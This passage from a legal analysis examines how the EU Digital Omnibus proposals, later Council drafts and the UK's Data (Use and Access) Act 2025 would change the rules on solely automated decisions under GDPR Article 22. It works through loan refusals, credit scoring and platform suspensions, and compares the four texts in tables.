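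| Contract | The decision is necessary for the contract | The same, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by software alone |
| Law | EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards | The same |
| Consent | The person explicitly consents | The same |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to comment and a right to contest | The same |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | The same |

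EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* objects that the new opening turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, which makes automated decisions seem normal. The change is smaller than it seems, because the word "only" means that a decision outside the three cases would still be unlawful. Nobody would have to object first, as the Court of Justice held of the current rule in *SCHUFA*. The new text would also remove the words "shall have the right", the best evidence that a person must object. But courts usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and a lender could argue that they should interpret conditions on a permission less strictly.

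The proposal also contains a drafting slip. It merges paragraphs 1 and 2 into a new paragraph 1, but paragraphs 3 and 4 and the Commission's recital still refer to the cases in paragraph 2. A court would probably read those references as meaning the new paragraph 1, since a lender could otherwise claim that the safeguards no longer cover anything.

The change to the contract exception matters more. Under the *Meta* test, the obvious less intrusive alternative to an automated refusal is a decision by an employee. The Commission's text would make that alternative irrelevant. Its recital 38 adds that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one. A lender would therefore have to compare automated systems with each other, but not with a human decision.

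The decision itself would still have to be necessary for the contract. Loan refusals would easily meet this test, because a lender must decide whether an applicant can repay before it lends. Uber's suspensions for suspected detours are more doubtful, because if automatically withholding the disputed fare protected passengers equally well, Uber would have to do that instead.

Credit agencies might benefit too. The exception refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", which need not be the controller that makes the decision. SCHUFA could therefore argue that its score is necessary for the bank's loan contract. Opponents could no longer rebut this just by saying that an employee could have assessed the applicant.

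### Is it a clarification?

The Commission describes its changes to the GDPR as clarifications that preserve the same level of protection, and says it is rewriting Article 22 to provide greater legal certainty. The current rule is uncertain, because the Commission's example of the contract exception, an online loan application, does not meet the Commission's own test of necessity.

The proposal resolves the contradiction by keeping the example and dropping the test, so it does more than clarify the rule. The Commission could have chosen a narrower solution, such as allowing automation where the volume of cases or the speed required makes human review unworkable. Card payments would qualify under that approach, but ordinary loans might not.

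The lender with 5,000 applications a day would need about 31 employees to review its 1,000 likely refusals, at a cost of €8,500 a day. If it may refuse automatically, it only has to review the refusals that applicants contest. At the 5% rate the Bundestag committee assumed for credit scores, that means 50 reviews a day, which would take fewer than two employees and cost €425.

EDRi's best argument is that companies could justify automated decisions by designing their services around automation. A lender that promises instant answers and employs nobody who can assess a loan could claim that it needs software to decide, although it created that need itself. EDRi calls this reasoning circular. It adds that the proposal departs from the strict meaning of necessity in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives a court a reason to interpret even the new text narrowly.

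EDRi also fears that human intervention will become a formality. The Commission would not change this safeguard, so the objection depends on companies automating more decisions without employing more reviewers. The German estimate of 15 minutes per challenge suggests that the concern is reasonable. But current law also allows brief reviews, and requiring that reviewers have enough time and authority would address the problem more directly than a strict necessity test.

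Business groups have supported the package mainly for other reasons. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus* (2026) welcomes it as a necessary first step and mentions fragmented data laws, uncertainty about pseudonymised data and the number of portals for reporting security incidents. The association also calls the package largely an administrative clean-up, which does not describe the contract exception well.

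### Who may ask for the data

Another part of the package could affect Article 22 indirectly. People usually need an access request under Article 15 to find out how software made a decision about them. The Commission proposes to let controllers refuse or charge for such a request if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data".

Uber could use this wording against drivers who want their data so they can dispute their pay or a suspension, by arguing that these are employment or commercial purposes. The drivers could answer that the regulation exists partly to let people challenge decisions based on their data, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. EDRi points out that workers and their representatives often have no other practical way to uncover unlawful automated decisions.

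Later Council drafts require the controller to demonstrate abusive intent. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text dated 21 May, gives the example of someone who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. It also mentions requests intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". A driver who collects evidence for a lawsuit is not trying to disrupt it, but the phrase is vague enough for a company to argue otherwise.

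The package would also excuse some small businesses from telling customers things they already know. A craftsman, for example, might not have to explain why he needs a client's address. The Commission's text excludes controllers that make solely automated decisions from this exemption, so a lender that makes such decisions would still have to inform applicants under Article 13.

### The Council drops the change and brings part of it back

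The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the package on 10 February 2026. Ten days later, the Council's rotating presidency circulated its first compromise on the GDPR. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, the compromise deleted both the new version of Article 22 and recital 38, so the existing article would have stayed as it was. EDRi welcomed the deletion and urged governments not to reopen the matter.

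They reopened it within two months. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, presents a new compromise that several governments had requested. It keeps the prohibition with limited exceptions and still treats Article 22 as a right. But it restores recital 38, which says that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be made without relying on software alone. The presidency described this as a clarification that would make the contract exception easier to apply. It also said that it had considered the joint opinion further when preparing the compromise.

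The May draft kept this approach. Its recital 38 restates the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, but adds that a human's ability to make the decision "does not prevent the controller" from leaving it to software. The recital also includes the sentence about choosing the less intrusive automated solution.

The package then stalled over other issues. *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* (Tar, 2026) reported that the presidency withdrew a later draft from the ambassadors' meeting on 26 June because it lacked support. Eight countries led by Germany had asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update by AAVIT, a Czech industry association that welcomed the delay. Some businesses opposed the Council's version because it changed too little. In Sweden, Svenskt Näringsliv's *Näringslivets uppmaning till medlemsstaterna*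 called for a return to the Commission's original ambition.

Ireland took over the presidency in July. The ambassadors discussed its compromise on 7 October without adopting it, and on 21 October agreed a mandate for negotiations with Parliament. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) identifies the 179-page text as document 14756/26. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

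Public debate about the mandate has mostly concerned cookies and the use of personal data to train AI. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian privacy organisation, attacks the mandate for creating "massive loopholes for AI". The May draft shows how the Council's approach to Article 22 would work, though the wording in the October mandate may differ.

Parliament has no position yet. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, and Rijo reports that noyb rated 248 of the centre-right EPP group's amendments as weakening privacy. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. It can start negotiating a final text with the Council only after that, so the Commission's wording could still return. As of December 2026, the current Article 22 applies in full.

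### What a recital can do

The Council's solution moves the point about necessity from the article to a recital, which lowers its legal status. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (C-162/97, 1998) that the preamble of an EU law has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. The Court added in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) that a recital cannot support an interpretation clearly contrary to a provision's wording.

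A recital can still decide a case if the article's wording is open to interpretation. The GDPR does not define "necessary", so a lender could cite recital 38 without contradicting the article. The Court has given recitals considerable weight in this area and relied on recital 71 in both *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

But the EU adopted recital 71 together with Article 22 in 2016, while recital 38 would belong to a different regulation a decade later. If that regulation left the contract exception as it is, the recital would explain a change that no article makes. An applicant could argue that lawmakers considered changing the exception, decided against it, and cannot make the same change through a recital. A lender would reply that lawmakers left the article alone because they thought it already meant what the recital says.

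The recital also allows two interpretations of necessity. On the broad one, it never matters that an employee could have made the decision. On the narrow one, the mere possibility of a human decision does not defeat the exception, but the lender must still give a good reason for automating, such as volume or speed. An applicant could then point out that reviewing likely refusals would cost the lender little. The recital's statement that a human alternative "does not prevent" automation favours the broad interpretation. The narrow one fits the *Meta* test better, and a court that wanted to reconcile the recital with that test could adopt it.

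### The British replacement

The United Kingdom copied the GDPR, including Article 22, into its own law when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR.

Unlike the EU text, Article 22A defines a decision based solely on automated processing as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. A significant decision is one with a legal or similarly significant effect, as in the EU.

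The definition rules out the argument that any human involvement, however small, is enough, but it does not specify how much time, information or authority a reviewer needs. The reference to profiling could help applicants, because a clerk who nearly always follows a credit score adds little to a decision that mostly depends on it. This resembles the "draws strongly" standard in *SCHUFA*, which British courts may consider but do not have to follow, because the Court of Justice made that ruling after the end of 2020.

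Article 22D lets ministers decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that certain kinds of human involvement do or do not count as meaningful. They could protect applicants, for instance by ruling that a review by someone who sees only a score does not count, but they could also rule that a quick approval is enough. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection authority, promised in June 2025 to update its guidance on automated decisions and develop a statutory code of practice on them.

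The biggest change is that a company may now make most significant decisions by software alone without relying on necessity, consent or an authorising law. It still needs a legal ground for processing the data, such as its legitimate interests, but it may not use the new ground of "recognised legitimate interests", which the Act created for purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies.

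In return, Article 22C requires four safeguards for every significant decision made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must give the person information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result. The duty to inform is useful because people who do not know that software made the decision are unlikely to ask for a review.

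Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for special categories of data. If a decision rests even partly on such data, software may make it alone in only two situations. In the first, the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the personal data behind the decision. In the second, the processing serves a substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g), and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

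This rule would matter for a British version of the Austrian job-seeker system. An employment office could generally let software assign people to groups without a specific law. But the Austrian score uses health impairments, so the office would need either explicit consent or to meet the second set of conditions. Leaving health out of the model would avoid the stricter rule, but the software would then judge people with health problems without taking those problems into account.

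British law also reduces the incentive to employ a reviewer like Ana, who has 90 seconds for each loan file. In the EU, a lender that qualifies for no exception breaks the law if a court finds her involvement meaningless. In Britain, the same finding only means that the lender must provide the four safeguards. Some lenders will therefore stop pretending that a person decides, so applicants will at least know that the decision is automated. Others may keep a nominal reviewer to avoid providing the safeguards, and the definition in Article 22A will be the main protection against this.

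### One refusal under four texts

Suppose the woman with the paid-off car loan applies to a lender whose software refuses her without human involvement. The lender uses no sensitive data, has not asked for her consent and cannot cite a law that authorises automated refusals. It handles enough applications to have a plausible business reason for automation, but it could afford to have employees check the refusals.

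| | Current EU law | Commission's text | Council draft of May 2026 | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed only in three cases | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |
| Must the refusal be necessary for the contract? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it matter that an employee could have decided? | Yes, if courts apply the *Meta* test | No | Probably not, but the point is only in a recital | No |
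| Is the automatic refusal lawful? | Doubtful | Very probably | Probably | Yes, with the safeguards |
| Can she get a human review? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What if the software also used her health data? | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | The same | The same | Explicit consent, or contractual necessity or legal authority plus a substantial public interest |

She can get the mistake corrected under all four texts if she asks for a human review. The choice of text matters more for people who do not ask. Suppose 40 of the lender's 1,000 daily refusals rest on similar outdated entries. If half of those 40 people notice the mistake and contest it, human intervention on request can help 20. Employees who checked every refusal and caught 75% of the mistakes would help 30, including people who would never have complained.

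The Digital Omnibus would make less difference to consumer credit and platform work, because two other directives give people rights in those areas regardless of what Article 22 allows. Neither directive applies in Britain. A British lender that offers loans to people in the EU must still comply with the EU's version of the GDPR for those customers, so it may need employees to check refusals of applicants in Dublin, even though its software can refuse applicants in Belfast without a human check.
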